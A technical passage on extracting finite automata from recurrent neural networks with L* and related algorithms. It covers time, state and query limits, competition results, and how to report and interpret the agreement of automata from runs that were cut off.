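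Weiss and colleagues therefore have a second reason to return the shortest counterexample they find, besides getting hypotheses that generalise better. Their teacher often has several candidates. When two strings lead to the same region of state vectors but to different states of the hypothesis, the teacher looks for a suffix that separates those two states. It then appends the suffix to every string that has reached the region so far and tests the resulting strings on the network, shortest first.

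Rivest and Schapire's variant reduces the number of queries by extracting one useful suffix from each counterexample. For a language with n Nerode classes and counterexamples of length up to m, Angluin's version can need on the order of |Σ|mn² queries, while the best algorithms need on the order of |Σ|n² + n log m. The length of the counterexamples therefore has little effect on the number of queries in the best algorithms, but it still affects the number of symbols, because a suffix can be almost as long as the counterexample it comes from. Kruger gives the number of symbols for one of these algorithms as |Σ|mn² + nm log m. It is an open problem whether this dependence on m can be avoided.

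### Twenty times as long for a few percentage points

Weiss and colleagues tested how much a longer run helps when L* does not finish. They generated ten random DFAs with ten states and ten letters, and trained four two-layer networks on each: an LSTM and a GRU at each of two hidden sizes, 50 and 100. None of the 40 networks learned its language well. The text gives their average test accuracy as below "0.8%", but this is a slip, since the averages in the results table are 0.74 to 0.79, or 74% to 79%.

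They extracted a DFA from each network five times, with limits of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 seconds, and started from an empty table each time. When time ran out, they kept the last complete hypothesis. The table shows its average number of states and its agreement with the network on random strings of length 1,000:

| Limit | LSTM, size 50 | LSTM, size 100 | GRU, size 50 | GRU, size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
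| 50 s | 116 states, 85% | 113 states, 77% | 132 states, 86% | 141 states, 76% |
| 100 s | 178 states, 86% | 200 states, 79% | 210 states, 86% | 174 states, 78% |
| 200 s | 300 states, 86% | 313 states, 80% | 352 states, 87% | 306 states, 78% |
| 500 s | 466 states, 88% | 532 states, 81% | 540 states, 89% | 567 states, 81% |
| 1,000 s | 810 states, 90% | 728 states, 82% | 830 states, 89% | 780 states, 81% |

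With twenty times as much time, L* produced DFAs with about six times as many states, but their agreement with the networks rose by only three to five percentage points. The networks with hidden size 50 were slightly less accurate than the larger ones, but their DFAs matched them better. A network's accuracy on its target language is therefore a poor predictor of how well a DFA can approximate the network.

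The longer runs used only about three more counterexamples. For the LSTMs with hidden size 50, the average rose from 5.9 to 9.1, so each additional counterexample led to more than 200 new states. Such growth is expected when a network's scattered errors keep creating new rows.

Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. At that rate, the nine or ten queries in a 1,000-second run take about 15 seconds in total. The teacher's first division of the state vectors can create 1,024 regions, and the runs ended with about 1,030, so the teacher had little refining to do.

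Updating the table took much longer. In every run with a 1,000-second limit, the longest round took at least 314 seconds. For the four shorter limits, it took at least 10, 48, 60 and 170 seconds, each between a fifth and a half of the limit.

L* can therefore produce its last complete hypothesis long before the time limit. In the extraction from the email network, it spent more than half of the 400 seconds filling a table that never produced another hypothesis, so a limit of 180 seconds would have given the same DFA.

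### What each kind of limit does

Besides time, a program can limit the size of the automaton, the amount of work or the strings that L* may ask about:

| Limit on | What it bounds | When to check it | Same result on another computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | how long the user waits | during both table filling and testing | no |
| states | the size of the DFA | whenever a prefix moves to the upper group | yes |
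| rounds | the number of hypotheses | after each hypothesis | yes |
| membership queries | how often the network runs | before each query | yes |
| symbols | how many steps the network takes | before each query | yes |
| string length | which strings L* can ask about | before each query | yes |

"Yes" assumes that the network gives the same answers on both computers and that the teacher makes the same random choices. AALpy's documentation recommends setting a random seed at the start of the program for this reason.

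Only a time limit directly controls how long the run takes, but the result then depends on the processor, the other programs running and the quality of the code. A faster computer may complete one more round and return a DFA with hundreds more states. If the program checks the clock only between rounds, the run can exceed the limit by as much as a whole round.

A limit on states has the same weakness if the program counts them only when a hypothesis is ready. For the language that depends on the twentieth-to-last letter, a limit of 1,000 states might not stop L* until its table had over a million distinct rows. It is better to count the distinct upper rows during the round and stop as soon as their number exceeds the limit.

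The number of rounds is easy to count but is a poor measure of the work done. A limit on rounds is more useful with Kearns and Vazirani's learner, which adds one state per round, because it also limits the number of states.

The number of symbols is probably the best measure for comparing networks or methods. It tracks the running time more closely than the number of queries does, and it does not depend on the computer. It leaves out the time spent comparing rows, which can be considerable in a simple implementation, so a time limit is still useful as a backup.

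A limit on string length serves a different purpose, which is to restrict L* to strings on which the network's behaviour matters. With a limit of 30 symbols, for example, L* never tests strings long enough to reveal the error of the network whose unit slowly loses its value, and can stop at the DFA of the target language. This is a good choice if only strings within the limit matter, but not if the purpose is to find out how the network behaves on longer ones.

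The teacher needs a limit too. In the bracket experiment, a single random search for a counterexample used more than half of one run's budget. A program can stop the search after a set number of strings, but it should then record that the search was cut short, because the hypothesis has not passed the full test.

### Bounded-L*

Bounded-L* is L* with limits on the number of states and the length of membership queries. It first appeared in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, and Mayr (2019) describes it at greater length in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*. Mayr considers a fixed number of rounds the obvious solution, but prefers these two limits because researchers typically measure the difficulty of a learning problem by the same quantities.

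The algorithm repairs the table as usual. If any query was longer than allowed, it stops and returns the last hypothesis. Otherwise it builds a new hypothesis and tests it on random strings. If the hypothesis passes or has too many states, the algorithm stops and returns it. Otherwise it adds the counterexample to the table and continues.

A limit on either the number of states or the length of strings guarantees that the run ends. Each hypothesis has more states than the one before, so the number of states eventually exceeds any fixed limit. There are finitely many strings up to a given length, so L* eventually needs a longer one. The guarantee from the length limit can be worthless in practice, since a ten-letter alphabet has more than 10^16 strings of up to 16 symbols.

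In the pseudocode, Bounded-L* checks neither limit during a round. It counts states only after building and testing a hypothesis, and the loop that repairs the table continues even after a query has exceeded the maximum length. It can therefore return a DFA with more states than the limit allows, and a very long round can make it stop late.

Mayr tested Bounded-L* on LSTMs trained on five datasets:

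| Target language | Test strings the network got wrong | Limit | Extracted DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the empty string and strings ending in a | none | none reached | the correct DFA in all 100 runs |
| a test language with three letters | 43% | 10 states | 6 different DFAs with 11 to 13 states |
| the same language, with different training data | 33% | queries of 12 symbols | 11 different DFAs with 4 to 27 states |
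| alternating bit protocol, a simple rule for resending lost messages | 25% | queries of 5 symbols | 2 different DFAs, with 2 and 4 states |
| valid sequences of actions in an online shop | 1 in 16,000 | 10 states and queries of 16 symbols | 6 different DFAs with 3 to 13 states |

In the second and third experiments, all 20 runs reached the limit. The DFAs from the second experiment disagreed with their network on less than 5% of test strings, although the network misclassified 43%. In the third experiment, every DFA disagreed with its network on more than 5%. The two networks were different, so these results do not show that limiting states works better than limiting query length.

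Runs on the same network vary because the teacher draws new random strings each time and so returns different counterexamples. With a fixed seed, a run always gives the same DFA, but another seed may give one with several times as many states. Repeating the extraction with a few seeds shows how much the result depends on chance.

For the online shop, the limit on query length equaled the length of the longest training strings. The network made only one error on 16,000 test strings, but it also accepted a sequence in which a customer empties the shopping cart and then buys its contents. Most of the extracted DFAs rejected this sequence, so they missed an important error in the network. Mayr does not say whether the limits caused them to miss it.

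### Limits of several hours

TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in extracting simple models from trained networks, provides results for much larger budgets. Its first track had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, including recurrent networks and transformers. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) describe their entry in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*.

L* finished on six of the networks in 16 to 161 seconds and found DFAs with two to ten states, which made practically no errors. On four others, the hypotheses kept failing the teacher's test or L* never submitted one. For these, Mayr and colleagues stopped the run every three hours, built a DFA from the unfinished table, and then continued with the same table:

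| Network | Running time | Equivalence queries | Membership queries | States | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 9 | 11.8 million | 38,400 | 8.4% |
| 9 | 18 hours | 3 | 5.1 million | 33,700 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 18 hours | 1 | 3.1 million | 18,300 | 5.2% |
| 11 | 21 hours | 0 | 4.8 million | 16,000 | 2.2% |

On network 11, L* did not submit a single hypothesis in 21 hours. A limit on rounds would not have stopped this run, and neither would a limit on states that the program checks only after each hypothesis.

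Here too, the teacher accounted for little of the work. Mayr and colleagues allowed an error rate of 1% at 99% confidence. By the formula in Mayr's thesis, nine tests at this setting require about 7,300 random strings in total, while network 1 took 11.8 million membership queries.

On network 8, the DFA became larger and less accurate the longer the run continued. Mayr and colleagues submitted their best result, a one-state DFA that rejects everything and had an error of 32.7%. Muškardin, whose team had the same problem, describes learning on this network in *TAYSIR Competition Report* as a practically infinite loop and found that stopping it at different points did not improve accuracy.

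For networks 9, 10 and 11, Muškardin's team used Kearns and Vazirani's learner with limits of 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, which also kept the DFAs to roughly as many states. They reported error rates of 0.007%, 0.014% and 0.007%. The percent signs may be a mistake, but even rates of 0.7%, 1.4% and 0.7% would be lower than those of the much larger DFAs above. The teams may have used different test strings in training and tuning, and building a DFA from an unfinished table can reduce accuracy. Still, running for many hours and building tens of thousands of states did not guarantee a better approximation.

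On network 1, the same team compared DFAs with 200 and 7,708 states. The larger one had 39 times as many states, but its error was only 37.5% lower.

### Learners that need less memory

Some later algorithms replace the observation table with a tree. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a prefix that represents a state. To find the state for a string, the learner appends the root's suffix to it, runs the network on the result and follows the branch for "accept" or "reject". It repeats this with the suffix at each branching point until it reaches a leaf.

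The learner queries only the suffixes on that path, whereas L* fills in a cell for every suffix in the table. Ten queries are enough to place a string in a well-balanced tree with 810 leaves. The tree has 809 branching points, and the DFA has 8,100 transitions. An observation table with 100 suffixes for the same DFA would have at least 810,100 cells.

Tree-based learners usually need more equivalence queries than L*. Garat and colleagues tried L* and two tree-based learners on random DFAs with about 1,000 states, using a teacher whose comparisons were exact but slow. L* took about four seconds and the other two took over 800. In a separate run on a 500-state DFA, equivalence queries took 251 of the 252 seconds. With a fast teacher that tried random strings, the tree-based learner was faster than L*. The choice of learner for a network therefore depends on how long its equivalence queries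 take.

Long counterexamples can still fill the tree with long suffixes. TTT, an algorithm by Isberner, Howar and Steffen, replaces them with shorter ones, which saves memory and shortens later queries. Weiss and colleagues suggest using it to speed up their extractions. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that L#, another recent option, needed fewer queries than other leading algorithms on a large set of benchmarks.

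None of these algorithms can finish on a non-regular language if the teacher is perfect. At most, they can build a larger DFA within the same budget.

### Stopping options in current libraries

AALpy's L* function has an optional limit on the number of rounds, `max_learning_rounds`. The example program *Extracting FSM From RNNs* sets it to three for a network trained on a Tomita language, to keep the automaton small and correct enough to draw. According to a comment in the code, "adversarial inputs will be found" otherwise, meaning strings that the network misclassifies. This limit hides the network's errors, so it is unsuitable for finding them.

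Lernen, a Ruby library, has an option with the same name, which is off by default. lstar-rocq, a formally verified library that includes TTT, requires a value called fuel. In programs of this kind, fuel is normally a number that decreases at each step, and the program stops when it reaches zero. The user therefore has to choose a limit in advance.

Users can add other limits in the code that runs their network, since the library calls the network for every membership query. That code can count queries and symbols, check the time and stop the program. The teacher should save each hypothesis as it arrives, because otherwise stopping the program in the middle of a round may lose the last one.

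### How to choose a budget

A short first run is usually worthwhile, because the extractions that finish tend to do so quickly. In the TAYSIR entry, none of the successful runs took more than three minutes. Weiss and colleagues used a limit of 30 seconds for their 180 networks trained on smaller random DFAs, and most of those extractions finished. The following procedure builds on this:

1. Set aside a fixed sample of strings for measuring agreement, and do not let the teacher use it. At 88% agreement, a sample of 1,000 strings has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is too large to detect most of the improvements in the time-limit experiment. With 10,000 strings, it is about 0.3 points.
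2. Measure how many symbols the network reads per second and convert the available time into a limit on symbols. If it reads 100,000 per second, five minutes correspond to 30 million. Set a somewhat longer time limit as a backup, and a limit on string length only if longer strings do not matter.
3. Run L* and record the number of states, suffixes, queries and symbols for each round, along with the time, the counterexample and the agreement on the fixed sample. AALpy prints the number of states in each hypothesis and separate totals for learning and testing.
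4. If L* reaches the limit, plot states and agreement against the number of symbols, with a logarithmic scale for the symbols. Continue only if agreement is still rising, and double the budget each time.
5. Stop if agreement stays the same or falls over two doublings, or if the DFA is already too large for its purpose.

A longer run should continue from the saved table if possible. Garat and colleagues added this option to their toolkit and tested it in five-minute stages on a DFA with 50,000 states. Weiss and colleagues started over for each of the five limits they compared, which takes 1,850 seconds in total to reach the result of a single 1,000-second run.

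If the first run produces no second hypothesis, there is nothing to plot, but the log still records the length of the last counterexample. If it was unusually long, a teacher that looks for shorter counterexamples may help. If it was short but the number of different rows keeps growing, more time is unlikely to help much.

The plot also gives a rough idea of how long further improvement would take. For the LSTMs with hidden size 50, agreement rose by five percentage points when the time increased from 50 to 1,000 seconds. If the trend continued, another five points would require increasing the time to 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and the DFA would have more than 5,000 states.

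Such trends are unreliable over short ranges. For the GRUs with hidden size 100, agreement stayed at 78% between 100 and 200 seconds, then rose to 81% at 500 seconds. Stopping after the first doubling without improvement would have missed this increase, so the procedure stops only after two such doublings.

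## What should be reported about an automaton from a cut-off run?

A DFA from a cut-off run is provisional. To judge it, readers need to know when the run stopped, how this DFA was chosen over the other candidates, which strings were used to compare it with the network, and how often the two agreed.

### Refuted or merely untested

If the run reaches its limit while L* is refilling its table, the teacher has already found a string that the last hypothesis misclassifies. If the run reaches its limit during the search for a counterexample, the teacher has not yet found an error in the hypothesis, which remains untested beyond the strings tried so far.

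| Where the run stopped | Status of the last hypothesis | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| filling the first table | there is none | the size of the unfinished table |
| refilling the table after a counterexample | refuted | the counterexample and the network's answer |
| searching for a counterexample | untested beyond the search | how many strings the teacher tried, how long they were and how it chose them |

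Weiss and colleagues report exactly when the time limit interrupted several of their runs. On aⁿbⁿ, L* had been updating its table for 53 seconds when time ran out. In the Dyck-3 run with short samples, the last counterexample, `a[(a[])]ab`, arrived five seconds before the limit. Counterexamples had therefore already refuted both final DFAs.

Limits on the number of states or query length can cause the same problem. Mayr points out that when Bounded-L* stops at one of its limits, the DFA it returns may have failed its last test, so the usual statistical guarantee does not apply.

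A hypothesis that was never refuted is not necessarily better than one that was. Both runs on the email network started from the same counterexample, so L* presumably built the same next hypothesis in each. The random teacher never refuted that hypothesis, but the teacher that uses state vectors found the counterexample `@@y.net` in 2.93 seconds. The last hypothesis for the bracket LSTM, although refuted, agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings.

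### Which automaton to hand over

When Weiss and colleagues' method runs out of time, it leaves two candidates to report, the last hypothesis from L* and the automaton that the teacher built from regions of state vectors. In their time-limit experiment, after 1,000 seconds on the LSTMs with hidden size 50, the hypothesis agreed with the network on 90% of strings of length 1,000 and the region automaton on 66%.

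The hypothesis was also much larger by then, with 810 states against 162. But size does not explain the difference, because after 50 seconds the hypotheses were the smaller automata and still agreed better:

| Network | Last hypothesis after 50 s | Region automaton after 50 s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size 50 | 116 states, 85% | 157 states, 66% |
| LSTM, size 100 | 113 states, 77% | 304 states, 62% |
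| GRU, size 50 | 132 states, 86% | 349 states, 69% |
| GRU, size 100 | 141 states, 76% | 508 states, 63% |

Weiss and colleagues suggest that L* takes more account of what can follow a prefix than the region automaton does. L* puts two prefixes in the same state only if the network gives both the same answer for every suffix in the table, whereas the region automaton uses only the classification and next step of each vector it visits. The teacher also looks for an error in the hypothesis before refining the regions, so most of the improvement is to the hypothesis.

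A third candidate is a DFA built from the unfinished table, as in the TAYSIR entry that stopped every three hours. The table might not be closed or consistent, so some transitions may have no destination or more than one, and the DFA may contradict recorded answers. Anyone who uses such a DFA should run it on every string in the table and report how many it misclassifies.

### When a later hypothesis is worse

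The last hypothesis fits more recorded answers than any earlier one, but it can still describe the network less well. In *Bigger is Not Always Better*, Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues (2014) measure quality by the length of the shortest counterexample and point out that this length can fall from one hypothesis to the next.

A language with only three strings, `aaa`, `bbb` and `bbaa`, is enough to show this. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, so it is wrong on just those three strings. Suppose the teacher returns `bbaa`, and L* checks the letter a before the letter b when it looks for inconsistencies. It then adds the suffixes a, aa and aaa. The table below leaves out the other transitions, all of which lead to the state of b or are already among the upper prefixes:

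| Prefix | ε | a | aa | aaa | Role in the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | start state |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejecting state |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | rejecting state |
| bba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | rejecting state |
| bbaa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accepting state |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | from ε, a leads to bb |
| bbb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | from bb, b leads to bbaa |

The prefixes `a` and `bb` have equal rows because appending `aa` to either gives an accepted string. Appending `b` gives an accepted string only for `bb`, but the table has no column for `b`. The second hypothesis therefore treats `a` like `bb` and wrongly accepts `ab`. This shortens the shortest error from three symbols to two.

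The new hypothesis is also worse on long strings. It accepts `babb`, `baabb` and infinitely many others. It accepts about 18% of long random strings, all wrongly, while the one-state hypothesis was right on every string of more than four symbols.

Smetsers and colleagues modify L* so that the shortest counterexample never gets shorter from one hypothesis to the next. Before submitting a new hypothesis, the modified L* finds a shortest string u on which the new and previous hypotheses disagree, and queries the network on u. If the new hypothesis is wrong on u, L* uses u as a counterexample and repeats the check with the revised hypothesis. Otherwise it submits the new hypothesis.

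This check needs only one string, a shortest string u on which the two hypotheses disagree. Suppose the new hypothesis has an error v that is shorter than every error of the old one. The old hypothesis is right on v, so the two disagree there, and u is at most as long as v. The old hypothesis is therefore also right on u, so the new one is wrong on u, and querying u reveals the error.

The check always ends, even if the network's language is not regular. Every new hypothesis classifies the teacher's last counterexample correctly, and the old one misclassifies it, so u is never longer than that counterexample. There are finitely many strings up to that length, and, as in the convergence argument, each can refute a new hypothesis only once.

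In the example, u is `ab`. The network rejects it, so L* adds it to the table. The next hypothesis has seven states and is correct. Finding the error took one membership query and no equivalence query. In preliminary experiments, Smetsers and colleagues found that their version needed fewer equivalence queries in practical applications.

Users may care about something other than the length of the shortest error. *Enhancing Automata Learning by Log-Based Metrics* (van den Bos, Smetsers and Vaandrager, 2016) extends the guarantee to distances that give each input sequence its own weight. One such distance counts the inputs needed to expose an error, starting from states that appear in a set of logs. The paper's results are for Mealy machines, which produce an output for every input symbol.

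Neither version guarantees that agreement on random strings will rise. In Mayr's experiment with a limit of ten states, the last automaton had the smallest error in the run, but on network 8 of the TAYSIR competition, longer runs gave worse automata. It is therefore best to save every hypothesis, compare them all on the same sample of strings, and report which one was chosen and by what rule.

### Automata with missing transitions

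Every hypothesis L* submits is complete, with a transition from every state on every symbol, even if the run is cut off. An automaton from another method, or from an unfinished table, may lack some transitions and so be unable to classify some strings. Its coverage is the share of strings it can read to the end.

Weiss and colleagues measured coverage when they tested quantisation, an older extraction method that divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals. They used two intervals, split at zero, which gives at least 2^50 regions. The program explored these regions from the start state for up to 500 seconds and left out the transitions it had not reached. For networks trained on ten-state languages with three letters, the averages were:

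| Network | States | Length 10 | Length 50 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, size 50 | 77,538 | 98% / 100% | 94% / 58% | 97% / 44% | 94% / 31% |
| LSTM, size 100 | 83,402 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 46% | 100% / 32% | 100% / 2% |
| GRU, size 50 | 100,417 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 40% | 99% / 27% | 98% / 14% |
| GRU, size 100 | 103,488 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 51% | 100% / 34% | 100% / 6% |

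The first figure in each cell is agreement with the network on the covered strings, and the second is coverage. Without the second figure, the automata for the LSTMs with hidden size 100 would look perfect at length 1,000, although they do not classify 98% of those strings. For the same networks, L* produced complete DFAs that averaged 23 states and agreed with the networks on 99% of all strings of that length.

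If agreement on the covered strings is *a* and coverage is *c*, the automaton gives the right answer on a fraction *ac* of all strings. Filling in the missing transitions could raise this to at most *ac* + (1 − *c*). For the LSTMs with hidden size 50, at length 50, the range is about 55% to 97%.

The covered strings are also a biased sample. Weiss and colleagues suggest that with so many regions, each vector the program visited may have had its own region. If so, high agreement on the explored part is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

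Sending every missing transition to a rejecting dead state makes the automaton complete, but it also makes the automaton reject strings for which it previously gave no answer. Anyone who does this should report the coverage from before the transitions were added.

### How to state agreement

A percentage of agreement means little without a description of the strings it was measured on. The last hypothesis for the bracket LSTM is correct up to depth 8 and rejects everything nested more deeply. The network was right on all of its roughly 44,600 training strings, so on that set the DFA can disagree with it only on balanced strings nested more than eight deep. At 99.98% agreement, there are about nine such strings. The DFA gets all of them wrong, but they barely lower the percentage.

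The problem would be even harder to detect with uniformly random strings. Among strings of 100 symbols over the same 28-symbol alphabet, fewer than one in a hundred million is balanced and nested more than eight deep. Only about 4% are balanced, so a one-state DFA that rejects everything would agree with a correct bracket network on about 96% of them. It helps to report the score of such a trivial DFA for comparison, and to give agreement separately for strings the network accepts and those it rejects.

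A report should also give accuracy by string length. In a uniform sample of the strings of up to 20 symbols over two letters, about half have exactly 20 symbols and 97% have at least 16. A DFA that is wrong on every string of up to ten symbols and right on all the others would still score about 99.9%. Weiss and colleagues avoid this by testing 1,000 strings at each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000.

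Each percentage needs an interval, because another sample would give a slightly different result. A common choice is the Wilson interval. If the DFA and the network agree on a share p of n strings, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 880 agreements in 1,000 strings, it runs from 85.8% to 89.9%.

If there is no disagreement in the sample, an upper limit on the true disagreement rate q is more useful. Setting the chance of missing every disagreement, (1 − q)^n, to 0.05 gives

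q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 0.3% for n = 1,000. This limit holds only for the distribution from which the strings came. Zero disagreements among random strings of length 100 would be compatible with the bracket DFA's complete failure at depth 9.

### Why the run's own samples do not count

Testing the DFA on strings that influenced the run makes it look more accurate than it is. After a counterexample is found, all later hypotheses classify it correctly by construction. A sample used to choose among hypotheses has a different bias, because the hypothesis with the best score may have scored well by chance. If 20 hypotheses each agree with the network on 88% of strings and their errors are independent, the best score on a sample of 1,000 strings will average about 90%. Real hypotheses from one run share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller.

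The same applies to the fixed sample that the budgeting procedure above uses to decide when to stop. The final figures should come from a new sample, drawn after the run has ended and the automaton has been chosen. A thousand strings at each of Weiss and colleagues' four lengths come to 1.16 million symbols, which a network that reads 100,000 symbols per second can process in only about 12 seconds.

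The teacher's last test is a partial exception. If it draws random strings after L* has built the hypothesis, they are new to that hypothesis, and even a failed test limits how wrong it can be. Mayr shows that if k of r strings reveal a disagreement, the true rate is, at confidence 1 − δ, at most

(ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the tenth test uses 199 strings. One disagreement gives a limit of 4.2%, which is still within the allowed 5%, and two give 6.5%. The formula is cautious: an exact binomial calculation gives about 2.4% for one disagreement.

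This limit applies only if the teacher checks the whole sample instead of stopping at the first error. It does not apply to a teacher that searches by state vectors, because the strings that teacher tries are not a random sample from any distribution.

### A specimen report

Most of the facts about the bracket LSTM's run are known, so it can serve as an example. Entries marked "invented" only show what to fill in.

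| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer LSTM, hidden size 50; balanced brackets among letters, 28 symbols | published |
| Training data | about 44,600 strings, nested up to 11 deep | published |
| Method | L* with a teacher that divides the state vectors into regions | published |
| Budget | 400 seconds | published |
| Point of stopping | refilling the table after the ninth counterexample | published |
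| Known error | the DFA rejects nine opening brackets followed by nine closing ones; the network accepts them | published |
| Time spent on finding counterexamples | 46.8 seconds | sum of published times |
| Automaton | ninth and last hypothesis, 10 states, no missing transitions | calculated from its depth |
| Rule for choosing it | best of nine on 1,000 balanced strings, not used again | invented |
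| Membership queries up to this hypothesis | 9,800 | invented |
| Agreement on the training set | 99.98% | published |

The sample results are all invented. Each row stands for 1,000 new strings drawn after the choice of automaton:

| Strings | Disagreements (invented) | Agreement at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| uniformly random, length 10 | 0 | at least 99.7% |
| uniformly random, length 100 | 0 | at least 99.7% |
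| balanced, nested 1 to 8 deep | 2 | 99.3% to 99.9% |
| balanced, nested 9 to 11 deep | 991 | 0.5% to 1.7% |

Readers often see only a drawing of the automaton, so the main facts belong in its caption too, as in this invented example: "This is the last hypothesis from an extraction stopped after 400 seconds. It is wrong on a known string with nine nested pairs of brackets. It rejects all strings nested more than eight deep, most of which the network accepts."

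## What does a cut-off run show about the network, and what does it not show?

A cut-off run proves a lower bound on the number of states in any DFA for the network's language, but it cannot prove that the language is not regular.

### What the table proves

Each counterexample proves that the network and the hypothesis disagree about a string, but not that the network is wrong about the target language. In Weiss and colleagues' email run, the teacher found seven counterexamples after the address they had supplied. The network misclassified three of them, including `25.net`. It correctly rejected the other four, such as `@@y.net`, which the hypothesis had wrongly accepted.

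If the table contains k prefixes whose rows all differ when the run is cut off, every DFA for the network's language has at least k states. Two prefixes with different rows belong to different Nerode classes, because a suffix in the table separates them, and a DFA needs a separate state for each class.

This proof uses only answers the network has already given, and assumes only that it always gives the same answer to the same string. The table does not have to be closed or consistent, and rows in the lower group count too. If some cells are still empty, two rows count as different only if they have different answers in a column filled for both. For example, the rows 0 1 ? and 0 ? 1 may still turn out to be equal.

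The last hypothesis for the email network had 134 states, so any DFA for the network's language has at least 134. The answers L* collected in its unfinished last round can raise this bound but not lower it, so an unfinished table is worth saving and its distinct rows are worth counting.

The argument also shows that a DFA with m states, where m is less than k, must have an error in at least k − m of the k rows. Prefixes that lead to the same state get the same row from the DFA, and at most one of their actual rows can match it, so at most m rows are fully correct. The 13-state DFA for email addresses therefore disagrees with the network in at least 121 of the 134 rows.

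The number of misclassified strings can be much smaller than the number of rows, because a string can appear in one row for each way of splitting it into a prefix and a suffix. If no string in the email table had more than 14 symbols, nine misclassified strings could account for all 121 rows. In the earlier parity example, one misclassified string accounts for all 101 extra states.

### What no table can prove

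A finite set of answers cannot show that a language is not regular, because some DFA always fits them all. Such a DFA can have one state for each prefix of each accepted string, plus a rejecting dead state for everything else. Even if the lower bound on the number of states reaches a million, the language could still be regular with, for example, a million and one Nerode classes.

Finitely many answers cannot show that a language is regular either. If we change a non-regular language, such as the balanced brackets, to match the network's answers on the queried strings, it stays non-regular, because adding or removing finitely many strings cannot make it regular. So every table fits both regular and non-regular languages.

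Only an argument about how the network computes can settle the question. On a real computer, rounding makes every network's language regular, but that does not determine whether the smallest DFA has 20 states or 16 million.

### Four explanations and how to test them

A run may reach its limit because the budget was too small for an otherwise manageable language, because the language is regular but needs a very large DFA, because it is not regular, or because the network makes scattered errors. On a real computer, "not regular" can only mean that the network keeps following a rule, such as counting, past the point that any run can reach.

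No test proves any of these explanations, but each of the following can make one more likely:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| budget too small | run L* again with a larger budget | the run ends, and a stricter teacher finds no error |
| large regular language | limit the string length and raise the limit in steps | the number of states stops rising |
| non-regular language | get counterexamples from another source | they continue the same pattern |
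| scattered errors | retrain the network with another random seed | the extra states disappear or record different errors |

If L* finishes when run again with a larger budget, the first budget was probably too small. If it is cut off again, we learn little more about the cause, because all four explanations allow for that.

**A limit on string length.** Compare a network that recognises balanced brackets at every depth with one that rejects everything nested more than 11 deep. If the teacher finds every error up to the limit and L* adds no unnecessary states, the two networks give these numbers of states:

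| Maximum string length | No limit on depth | Depth up to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 40 | 22 | 13 |

A limit of 30 symbols is enough to tell the two networks apart, but 20 is not. The number of states may also level off and then rise again, so a plateau is evidence only about the lengths tested.

The teacher can also look for counterexamples among strings drawn at random, taken from the training data or built from the hypothesis. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used the learned automaton to guide their tests and found errors in automata from other extraction methods. If such a search also returns ever deeper brackets, the pattern probably comes from the network and not from the original teacher. Not finding the pattern is weaker evidence, since random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets.

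The length of the test strings matters too. Ye and colleagues varied it in their experiments on DFAs with randomly flipped answers. With 0.1% of answers flipped, they measured how many times closer the learned DFA was to the original than the noisy answers were:

| Average length of test strings | Times closer to the original |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 8.9 |
| 199 | 10.9 |
| 999 | 1.8 |

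Very short test strings may not distinguish languages well enough, while very long ones may lead the learner to fit the noise. A cut-off run that used very long test strings may therefore be worth repeating with shorter ones.

For Tomita 6, Weiss and colleagues first trained a GRU that reached only 78% validation accuracy. After further attempts with slightly different settings, they trained one with perfect accuracy, and L* extracted the correct DFA from it in under a second. This shows how much training runs can differ, but they do not report an extraction from the first network, so we don't know how L* would have behaved on it.

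A retrained network can also make new errors in place of the old ones, so it is better to compare the misclassified strings than just the numbers of states. If two networks misclassify unrelated strings, their errors are probably accidents of training. If both wrongly accept the same kind of string, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the architecture.

Such errors are common even after a lot of training. Weiss and colleagues mention a network that Gorman and Sproat trained on 22 million examples to normalise numbers. It made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples, but it did make errors on a separate test set of 240,000, at a rate below 0.01%.

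More than one explanation of a cut-off run can be true at once. The GRU trained on brackets mixed with letters followed the nesting rule up to depth 8 and then accepted an unbalanced string, so its run contained both a non-regular pattern and an error.

### Why a run that ends proves no more

If the teacher accepts a hypothesis with k states, the lower bound is still only that the network's language needs at least k states. What else the acceptance shows depends on how thoroughly the teacher searched for counterexamples.

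If a sampling teacher enlarges its samples in each round by the formula given earlier, it has at most probability δ, over the whole run, of accepting a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such strings. The sample for the i-th hypothesis is large enough to keep the probability of wrongly accepting it below δ/2^i, and these bounds sum to δ over i = 1, 2, 3, ….

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same sample sizes to learn automata that can handle nesting, and treats the network as a black box that only accepts or rejects strings. The guarantee holds for any black box, so it cannot show that the network's language is regular. It also does not cover strings that the chosen distribution almost never produces.

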